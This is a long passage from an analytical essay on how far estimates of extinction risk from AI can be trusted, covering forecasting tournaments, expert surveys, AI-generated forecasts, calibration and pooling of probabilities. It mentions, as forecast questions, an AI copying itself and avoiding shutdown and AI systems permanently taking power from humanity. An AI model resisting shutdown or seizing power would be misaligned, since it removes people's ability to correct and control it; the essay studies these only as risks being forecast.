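All of these estimates contain judgement, so a critic cannot reject Hubinger's 10% merely for containing it. But the data constrain the asteroid estimate more tightly. An astronomer who put the chance of a large impact this century at 10% would have to explain away the craters, the telescope surveys and the orbits of hundreds of known asteroids. Someone who raised or lowered the AI estimate tenfold would have to contradict other people's arguments, but no comparable set of measurements.

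By this standard, the influenza estimates belong closer to p(doom) than to the asteroid figure, although they use a formula and accident records. The limit on natural extinction belongs near the asteroid figure. Choosing different fossils and confidence levels can change that limit by a factor of sixty, but none of those choices would make a 10% risk per century believable unless modern life has made the old dangers far worse.

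## Whether judgement about unprecedented catastrophes can be tested

No measurements constrain p(doom), so the main check left is on the judgement of the people who estimate it. Nobody will ever score a forecast of human extinction, but forecasters can also answer questions whose outcomes will be known within a few years, and those answers show how good their judgement is. Since 2022 researchers have collected both kinds of forecast from the same people, hoping to learn whose estimates of extinction to believe.

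### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest of these experiments, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear war and related subjects. The 172 questions covered periods from the next two years to the rest of the century.

Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. They read a summary of another team's discussion before giving their last answers. Because the organisers could not offer a prize for being right about extinction, they experimented with bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Someone who can predict the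 other side's answers probably understands its arguments, although a predictable opinion can still be wrong. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates for every source of risk.

The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Extinction here meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For a global catastrophe, an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, they were 3% and 0.38%.

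In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but the ratios between their estimates were similar. A commenter on the announcement reports that the experts put extinction from nuclear war at 0.55% and the superforecasters at 0.074%, which is a ratio of about seven. For AI, the ratio was about eight. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear war, so a good part of the disagreement seems to be about how dangerous the world is in general.

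Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for persuasion. Some participants blamed the format, in which teams argued through written comments. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the reasoning. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so some of the gap between the groups may exist because people who were already worried about these risks chose to study them.

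The published medians can look more certain than they are. The 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' extinction estimate is narrow, with an upper end only twice the lower one. But this interval measures how much the median would vary if the organisers recruited other superforecasters. It does not measure how close the median is to the truth, since a thousand people who shared the same mistake would also produce a very narrow interval.

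### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time, and described the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven AI specialists who were very worried. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the worried group, and people in the effective altruism community recommended others. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued, this time with video calls as well as written comments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

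Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants. Many people said the arguments they had heard were not why they had changed their estimates.

Misunderstanding can't explain much of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including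 a large fall in population or well-being, the median estimates were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. So the dispute is largely about how soon a disaster could come and how complete it would be.

The groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried participants pointed out that when humans arrived on a continent, most of its large mammals usually died out. This is another case of reference class tennis, and eight weeks of debate did not settle it.

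The participants also searched for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

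An invented example shows why answering even a good question does so little to narrow the disagreement. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% would move to 1% after such a finding, and a worrier at 20% would move to 25%. The sceptic's estimate would rise eightfold, but the gap would grow from about 20 points to 24. It could narrow only if the finding never came. In that case, if the worrier had thought the finding 60% likely, their estimate would have to fall to 12.5% to be coherent.

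Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers may be a sensible way to use other people's knowledge, but it also means that members of each group are partly waiting for one another to change their minds.

A commenter on the project drew a firmer conclusion: if an argument cannot persuade clever people whom the organisers chose for their record of accurate forecasts, it is nowhere near good enough to justify belief in a long, complicated story about the future. His point would be strong if superforecasters had proved better than the experts at forecasting AI, but they have not.

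### The first 38 results

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

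Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Such rules do well over two or three years because most things change little in that time. Applied to extinction each year, the no-change rule would be wrong only in the year extinction happened.

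The largest surprises came from AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results on three standard tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
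| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for AI.

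How strongly the AI results favour the experts depends on how many separate pieces of evidence they contain. Multiplying the probabilities in the table gives 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, a likelihood ratio of about 65. This calculation treats the four results as independent, but much the same advances in language models produced all of them. If they count as one piece of evidence, the average probabilities of 24.6% and 9.7% give a ratio of about 2.5.

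Even the larger ratio would support the experts' view of how fast AI improves, which is a different matter from whether it will kill everyone. The risk by 2100 can be written as

P(extinction from AI) = P(powerful AI) × P(extinction if powerful AI)

People who underestimate the speed of progress will mainly set the first factor too low. The sceptics of 2023 already put it at 90%, so raising it to 100% would increase their estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

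Faster progress could also affect the second factor, because it leaves less time to make systems safe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median AI expert put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If the risk of extinction also rose fivefold, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become 1.9%, still below the experts' 3%. This is a rough guide, since the fivefold difference comes from other people's answers about a milder disaster. The superforecasters' mistake is a good reason to raise their estimate, perhaps severalfold, but it doesn't justify an estimate near 50%.

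The organisers had also hoped that the most accurate participants would share a view of the long-term risks, but they did not. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero.

### New panels in 2026

The survey with the slow and rapid scenarios, held in May and June 2026, was the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Without assuming any particular speed of progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. LEAP defined a catastrophe in nearly the same way as the 2022 tournament.

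For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the experts' median was 10%, half the figure from the tournament's experts in 2022. AI had meanwhile advanced faster than the tournament's participants expected, so it would be surprising if experts had become less worried. The difference is more likely to have arisen because the two studies recruited different kinds of expert, since the median depends heavily on who counts as an expert.

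LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's median was 35%. The superforecasters were more worried than the experts here, which matches their answers to Carlsmith's premises. They expected AI systems to be hard to make safe but doubted that the failures would grow into a catastrophe. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. That implies a probability of about 16% or 17% by 2031, which people can check fairly soon.

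In September the institute added forecasts made by AI. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the median answer of four leading models, each of which searches the web, reads sources and briefly explains its probabilities. The institute repeats the exercise every week. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that on 10 September, AIRO's estimate of the chance that a catastrophe immediately caused by AI would kill at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

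The institute argues that these numbers should be taken seriously because a model matched the superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the questions with known answers are mostly about the very near future. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is fair and applies to any new test. Professional forecasters still beat the bots in a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026. The four models have also learned from much the same text, including people's published estimates of p(doom), so their agreement adds little evidence beyond those estimates.

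A survey with a much lower threshold for catastrophe produced much higher estimates for the years to 2030. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk from AI. For 18 of these risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10% if governments and companies carried on as usual. The average was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. With practical safeguards, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

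In that study, catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina, which cost more than $100 billion, would meet the threshold for losses. A global catastrophe as LEAP defines it would kill over 800 million people, which would make it worse than any disaster in history. The two panels' estimates of "catastrophe" are therefore not directly comparable.

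| Panel | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Sceptics and worriers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, worriers 20% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 5% |
| AIRO models, 2026 | An event caused by AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12.3% |
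| Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or civilisation-scale harm, from dangerous capabilities | Late 2030 | 21.5% |

The low threshold makes Saeri and colleagues' forecasts testable. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing such harm by late 2030, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The risks overlap a great deal (an AI that helped to build a biological weapon would fit two categories), so the implied chance is lower, but it can't be less than 21.5%. LEAP's experts gave only about a 16% chance by 2031 to an event with the same financial threshold and a far lower threshold for deaths. Part of the difference may be because LEAP left out harms to democracy or privacy and used medians instead of averages. It is still hard to believe that both panels are well calibrated.

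### A million forecasts and a hidden habit

In October 2026 a team led by Michael Gilead, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, published the largest test so far of whether crowds' probabilities can be trusted. The team compared 1,014,122 forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from Metaculus and three markets where people bet on future events (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold). They were made between a few hours and several years ahead. Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, as Tabarrok (2026) sums up the result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. *The knowability of the future*, an earlier version of the team's paper, adds that the forecasts were well calibrated even early on, when little information was available.

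This is strong evidence that numbers for one-off events are not always meaningless. Each war or election in the data happened only once, but the probabilities, taken together, matched the frequencies. They did not match in some of the areas closest to existential risk. The crowds overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of those involving elections, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Gilead told Globes, in *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics, and that forecasts were less accurate for more distant events.

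Even a record this long can fail to reveal errors in the range of probabilities that matters for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%, however unlikely the event. They calculate that detecting this error would take about 100 million questions under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

A simplified version of the sum shows where such numbers come from. Suppose the true probabilities of the questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Only one question in a hundred then has a true probability below 1%, and on those questions the habit adds 0.01²/3, or about 0.000033, to the average Brier penalty. Averaged over all the questions, that is 0.00000033. Luck moves the penalty on a typical question by about 0.2, and its effect on the average of N questions is about 0.2/√N. For luck to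 shrink to the size of the fault,

0.2/√N = 0.00000033, so N ≈ 370 billion

Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for the habit is larger relative to the effect of luck, and the same method gives about 400 million. Both answers are within a factor of about four of Narayanan and Kapoor's.

But an overall score is a poor way to detect this fault. A tester can ignore the elections and football matches and collect only events to which the forecaster gave 1%. Suppose there are 300 of them, all independent, and none happens. If 1% had been right each time, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So a few hundred well-chosen questions can reveal a fault that would take a trillion mixed questions to show up in an overall score. The same reasoning gave the upper limit of 3/T for volcanic eruptions, with years in place of questions.

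The tester has to choose independent questions before knowing the answers. Three hundred questions about whether particular countries will use nuclear weapons in the same year are closer to one observation than to 300. The number of questions needed also grows as the probabilities shrink. Testing whether someone's 0.01% forecasts are too high takes about 30,000 cases in which the event doesn't happen, and testing one-in-a-million forecasts takes three million. In practice, a track record can show that a forecaster exaggerates 1% risks, but it can't show whether a risk is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

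Some evidence suggests that crowds exaggerate small chances. *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?*, an analysis of Metaculus data, finds that large groups were often very accurate but gave unlikely events too high a probability. This tendency could turn a risk of one in a million into 1%, but it could not produce Hubinger's 10%. The tournament's superforecasters did not show it, since at least half of them put extinction from AI at 0.38% or less.

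### Percentages and odds

The form of a question can affect an estimate more than any habit of the forecaster. In the survey of American graduates described earlier, the median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for it as "1 in X". The passage from the tournament report that titotal quotes shows a similar drop for extinction caused by AI, from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

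AI made up a similar share of the total risk in both pairs of answers, two-fifths in percentages and half in odds. These are medians, so the comparison is loose, but the graduates seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers and almost no idea of how large the AI risk or the total risk is.

People who only mean "very unlikely" may write 1 or 2 when asked for a percentage, but when asked for "1 in X" they can easily add zeros. The second question also came with examples of rare events, which could have led people to give tiny answers. Commenters on the announcement therefore proposed testing the effects of the format and the examples separately. One group would see very rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, while another would see common events written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a throw of a die. If the examples are responsible,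 the first group should give tiny answers and the second should not.

An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that a weaker effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of only 1,000, instead of the 600,000 seen among the graduates, their 0.38% would become 1 in 260,000. This is a serious weakness in surveys that ask people for a percentage without preparing them. It matters less for an estimate like Carlsmith's, because he built it from premises with probabilities like 40% or 65%, which are natural to express as percentages.

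### Delphi and Cooke's weighting

Researchers have two established ways to get more out of a panel of experts than a simple average. One is the Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used over three rounds. Experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Anonymity prevents a famous name from carrying extra weight, and reading the reasons allows people who disagreed only because they had understood a definition differently to notice and correct the misunderstanding.

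Any disagreement left after the last round should therefore be real, and there was plenty. IDM reports that when the experts named their top three concerns, even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. But Delphi cannot show who is right. If a whole panel shares a false assumption, its members will find one another's reasons convincing. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

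The mathematician Roger Cooke designed a method that tests the experts. Before asking about the unknown quantity, the analyst asks each expert some "seed" questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows the answers and the expert does not. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. A well-calibrated expert's 5% to 95% ranges should miss the truth about once in ten questions. The chance that such an expert would miss six or more times out of ten is about one in 7,000, so Cooke's method gives little or no weight to someone who does. Among experts who pass, those with narrower ranges get more weight, because a range so wide that it can't miss is useless.

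Suppose one expert puts a risk at 2% and another at 20%. A plain average is 11%. If their answers to the seed questions give the first expert a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the combined estimate is 5.6%. Engineers and volcanologists have used the method for hazards they can't measure directly. Its great merit is that it gives no weight to an expert's reputation unless the expert can also answer the seed questions.

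Giving more weight to accurate participants would probably have changed the average estimate of extinction risk very little in the 2022 tournament, because accuracy on the 38 questions was unrelated to those estimates. The method also works only if skill on the seed questions carries over to the question that matters. Nobody can write seed questions about other human extinctions in the way they can ask a volcanologist about other eruptions.

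### Whether skill carries over to extinction

The usual tests of forecasting skill do not cover unprecedented catastrophes. The organisers of the tournaments that identified superforecasters mostly chose questions they expected to have probabilities between 10% and 90%, because nobody can show much skill on questions that are nearly certain or hopelessly hard. For forecasts decades ahead, *Long range subjective probability* (2016) looks for questions of similarly moderate difficulty and suggests asking about things that change slowly, such as national borders or the number of countries with nuclear weapons. When Tetlock and his colleagues scored forecasts of this kind, some made 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes of borders, so expertise did not help consistently even on slow-moving questions in world politics.

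The evidence is even thinner for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The tournament has now supplied a few, but they could hardly have shown whose view of extinction was better, because its most and least worried participants had largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions. If two people expect the same things to happen by 2030, what happens by then can't show whose forecast for 2100 is better. The lack of correlation between accuracy and worry may therefore be due more to the questions than to the participants.

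Some questions due in 2030 should distinguish better between the superforecasters and the experts. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have made a second large mistake in the same direction, and people will have good reason to stop relying on them to judge how fast AI can change the world. If he doesn't, the result will hardly count against the experts, who gave that outcome a 91% chance.

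Questions like the one about METR are closer to the danger itself, because an AI that copied itself and avoided shutdown would confirm part of the argument that AI could cause disaster. In principle, forecasters could build a record on each step that can happen without killing everyone, including whether AI systems seek power, how much damage they do and how quickly people correct them. Such a record would be relevant to most of Carlsmith's premises, but not to the fifth, that AI systems permanently take power from nearly all of humanity, to which Carlsmith gave 40% and the superforecasters 5%.

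## What a decision needs from a disputed probability

No forecasting record can yet show whether the chance of extinction from AI is closer to 0.38% or 50%. A government may still be able to act sensibly, depending on what it wants the number for. Beard and colleagues expect people to keep quantifying existential risk to communicate risks, decide what to research and form policy.

Probability estimates need the least precision when they are used for communication. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that most estimates serve only to signal that some group of experts thinks the risk is significant, and giving the order of magnitude is enough for that.

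Setting priorities depends on the ratios between risks. Ord's estimates for AI and asteroids differ by a factor of 100,000, so a tenfold error in either would not change which looks more dangerous. His estimates for AI and engineered pandemics differ by a factor of about three, and he thinks each could easily be wrong by that much, so the estimates are a poor guide to which deserves more money. A funder also needs to know how far people can reduce each risk. In Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, Beard says this is what matters, and that it rarely matters to a decision whether the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 1 in 2,000 or 2 in 2,000.

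For policy, the precision needed depends on how close the estimate is to the point at which the right choice changes.

### When a better estimate is worth having

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods of estimating existential risk on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, usefulness and accessibility (how easily a small research group could apply them). The table gives five of the ratings.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Usefulness | Accessibility |
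|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument and similar | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Survey of experts | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Delphi and similar methods | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Adapting a large existing model, such as a climate model | High | High | High | Very low |

Baum, in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), points out that only the methods that are hard to use give good results. He therefore thinks that before researchers work on a better estimate, they should ask whether it would affect a decision. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is good whatever the size of the risk. Baum adds that decision-makers often care more about what they can learn from the analysis than about the final number.

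His own analysis, like the earlier calculation for asteroids, multiplies the chance of an event such as nuclear war by the chance that the event is severe enough to be an existential catastrophe. Arms control lowers the first factor, and emergency food stocks lower the second. Halving either halves the risk, so a planner can compare the two policies without knowing the total. But the second factor is hard to estimate. A reader who introduced *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* on a forum noted that nobody knows how severe an event would have to be. Civilisation might or might not recover if every state collapsed and 99% of people died.

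Beard, Rowe and Fox accept the trade-off in their reply to Baum, but think their field could easily improve on both counts. Estimators could explain their reasoning and state their uncertainty with little extra effort. In the original study, Beard and colleagues blamed these omissions on concern for reputation. Experts who admit uncertainty may seem less credible, and explaining their reasoning gives others a chance to find mistakes in it.

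### A break-even calculation

Suppose a measure costs c and removes a fraction f of the risk of a loss L. If the probability of the loss is p, the measure is worth p × f × L on average, so it pays for itself when

p > c / (f × L)

A measure that costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of a 10,000-unit loss is worthwhile if the risk is above 1/(0.1 × 10,000), or 0.1%. Its expected benefit is 3.8 units at the superforecasters' 0.38% and 500 units at Irving's 50%. The measure is therefore worthwhile on both estimates, although one is about 130 times the other. At a risk of 0.01%, the expected benefit is only 0.1 units, so the measure is not worthwhile.

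An opponent of this measure therefore has to show that the risk is below 0.1%, which is also a confident claim. Arguing that 50% is absurdly high is not enough. The next table shows what happens as the price rises.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even risk | At 0.01% | At 0.38% | At 5% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.1% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 units | 1% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
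| 100 units | 10% | No | No | No | Yes |
| 600 units | 60% | No | No | No | No |

The dispute about very high estimates matters most for the measures in the third row, which only someone who believes one of those estimates would accept. A long halt to AI development is probably one of these measures. People who want a halt therefore need a high estimate that withstands scrutiny, while people who want companies to report accidents may not need one.

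The table assumes that everybody agrees about f, but pessimists often think modest measures achieve very little. Someone who puts the risk at 50% but believes the one-unit measure would remove only a ten-thousandth of it should value the measure at half a unit and reject it. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% but thinks the measure would remove a tenth of it should accept. A person with a higher estimate of the risk may therefore see less reason to take a modest measure.

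A measure can also create risks of its own. A restriction on AI might delay research that would have stopped a pandemic, or move the work to a less careful country. If the measure adds a probability r of the same loss, the break-even point becomes

p > (c/L + r) / f

If r is 0.1%, the one-unit measure is worthwhile only when the risk is above 1.1%, so the superforecaster and the pessimist no longer agree. If restrictions make an AI disaster itself more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, f is negative. A higher p(doom) is then a stronger reason to oppose restrictions, and refining its estimate won't help the two sides agree until they settle whether restrictions work.

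### Pooling the estimates of people who disagree

A government that consults several experts may want a single figure from them. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.1%, 5% and 90%. The arithmetic mean is about 32%, and the median is 5%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability to odds, multiplies the three together and takes the cube root:

(0.001/0.999 × 0.05/0.95 × 0.9/0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.078

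Odds of 0.078 to 1 are a probability of about 7%. The table shows how each result changes if the government leaves out the highest or the lowest answer.

| Answers in the pool | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 32% | 5% | 7% |
| Without the 90% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Without the 0.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 41% |

Dropping the pessimist cuts the arithmetic mean to about a twelfth, which would be enough to reject the 100-unit measure but not the one-unit measure. Anyone who drops the 90% estimate for being extreme should also have a reason for keeping the 0.1% estimate, which is more confident. It implies odds of 999 to 1 against, compared with 9 to 1 in favour for the 90% estimate.

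The arithmetic mean is the right choice for someone who thinks that one of the three experts has the right theory but has no idea which. If there is a one in three chance that the pessimist's 90% estimate is right, the risk must be at least 30%, however low the other estimates are. Someone who trusts the pessimist less can give that estimate less weight instead of discarding it. If it gets a weight of 1% and the other two estimates share the rest equally, the average is about 3.4%. The pessimist's estimate contributes 0.9 percentage points of that average, which is still nine times the break-even risk for the one-unit measure.

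The median suits a large survey in which some people may have answered carelessly or exaggerated for effect. If the pessimist's 90% became 99.99%, the median would stay at 5%. But Beard and colleagues note that multiplying a group's median chance that someone builds superintelligence by its median chance that this leads to extinction can give a very different answer from the group's median for extinction. They also report Alexey Turchin's argument that the median forecast can be the wrong one to plan around, because safety measures have to be ready by the earliest date a dangerous AI might plausibly arrive, and the median date may be decades later.

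The geometric mean of odds is most defensible when the experts are about equally competent and their errors are as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten. It also gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled. Suppose all three experts see evidence that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The pooled figure rises from 7% to 28% in either order, whereas the arithmetic mean gives 40% if they update first and 70% if they pool first. In the discussion under *Dissolving AI Risk*, the essayist calls the geometric mean of odds a sound default for estimates of AI risk, but grants that there is a reasonable case for simple means.

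The weakness of the geometric mean of odds is that one person who is nearly certain can outweigh everyone else. Scribner lists Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, Amodei at 10% to 25% and Hinton at 10% to 20%. These figures don't all describe the same outcome, but they illustrate the problem. Using the midpoints of the two ranges, the median is 19%, the arithmetic mean is 38% and the geometric mean of odds is 76%, about three times the highest figure the other three men gave. Adding LeCun at 0.01% lowers the geometric mean to 28%. A panel that uses this method should therefore ask anyone who gives an answer very close to 0% or 100% whether they really mean it.

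### Policies for a range of risks

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather not choose a figure. They demand policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and their reader wanted the policies to help if the risk is high, too. They also ask for policies that are compatible with a range of estimates. The Metaculus employee who replied to their essay in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* asked, "what range?"

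Three invented policies show why the question matters. The possible loss is again 10,000 units. Accident-reporting rules cost 1 unit, prevent 2 units of everyday harm and remove a hundredth of the risk. A subsidy for openly released models brings 20 units of ordinary benefit but raises the risk by a twentieth. Strict licensing costs 50 units and removes a fifth of the risk.

| Policy | Net benefit if the risk is zero | Net benefit if the risk is 10% |
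|---|---|---|
| Accident-reporting rules | +1 | +11 |
| Subsidy for open models | +20 | −30 |
| Strict licensing | −50 | +150 |

If a policy only has to help when the risk is negligible, the subsidy passes, but if it also has to help when the risk is 10%, only the reporting rules do. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies to be compatible with a range of risk estimates. That might exclude the subsidy too if the range goes high enough, but they don't say how high it goes.

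Licensing fails both tests, though it would be by far the best of the three policies if the risk were 10% and would do more good than harm at any risk above 2.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept losing that benefit because they think a state needs grounds that citizens can examine before it restricts them. Governments can reasonably start with policies that pass both tests, because people who disagree about p(doom) can support them now. But a government that adopts only those policies has in effect decided that the high estimates are wrong, or at least that it may not act on them.

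The economist Charles Manski argues that analysts should report a range when that is all they know, instead of pretending to be certain, and that decision theory can then help to choose a policy. One rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 10,000 units of value, its probability is somewhere between 0.01% and 50%, and a measure costing 100 units would remove a tenth of that risk. Adopting the measure wastes about 100 units if the risk is 0.01%, while rejecting it gives up a net gain of 400 if the risk is 50%, so adopting it is the minimax-regret choice.

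Under this rule, a government would pay up to about 250 units for the measure. If it lowered the top of the range from 50% to 5%, it would pay at most about 25. The rule removes the need for a single best estimate, but it makes the decision depend heavily on the highest estimate the government is willing to consider.

### Scenarios instead of numbers

Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI. He writes that the mainframe planners in his story should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer. A scenario can suggest what to do, which a bare 10% can't. If the danger is that criminals will steal a model and use it to design a plague, companies need better security. If the danger is that people will gradually hand over power stations and armies to machines, better security won't help much, and governments need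 to limit what they delegate.

However, a government can't prepare equally for every scenario, and without probabilities it may choose the most vivid one. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* therefore recommends using numbers alongside scenarios. On this view, a forecasting exercise helps policymakers mainly by identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe, and the exact spread of p(doom) estimates matters less. Carlsmith's report is a good model because it divides its scenario into six steps and gives a probability for each.

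Harford also sees some value in forecasting smaller disasters, because people can observe them and perhaps learn something about larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise support forecasts of AI milestones, but warn that the definitions can be misleading. When they wrote the essay, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question was really about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

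### The Pascal's wager objection

In the break-even formula, the risk needed to justify a measure falls as the possible loss grows. Many people who worry about extinction count the loss of all future generations, which can make the possible loss enormous. Hear This Idea describes a calculation by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who gives humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion years. Humanity's expected future is then at least 10 billion years, but this figure depends on two additional subjective probabilities.

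If the loss is 10 billion units instead of 10,000, the one-unit measure is worthwhile at any risk above one in a billion, and LeCun should then support it, as Yampolskiy does. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs whatever a person gives up by believing.

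Reasoning from infinite losses is flawed because it can justify opposite policies. If extinction is an infinite loss, the calculation supports any policy with even a tiny chance of preventing it. A ban on AI has such a chance, but so does a crash programme to build AI that could stop a deadly plague.

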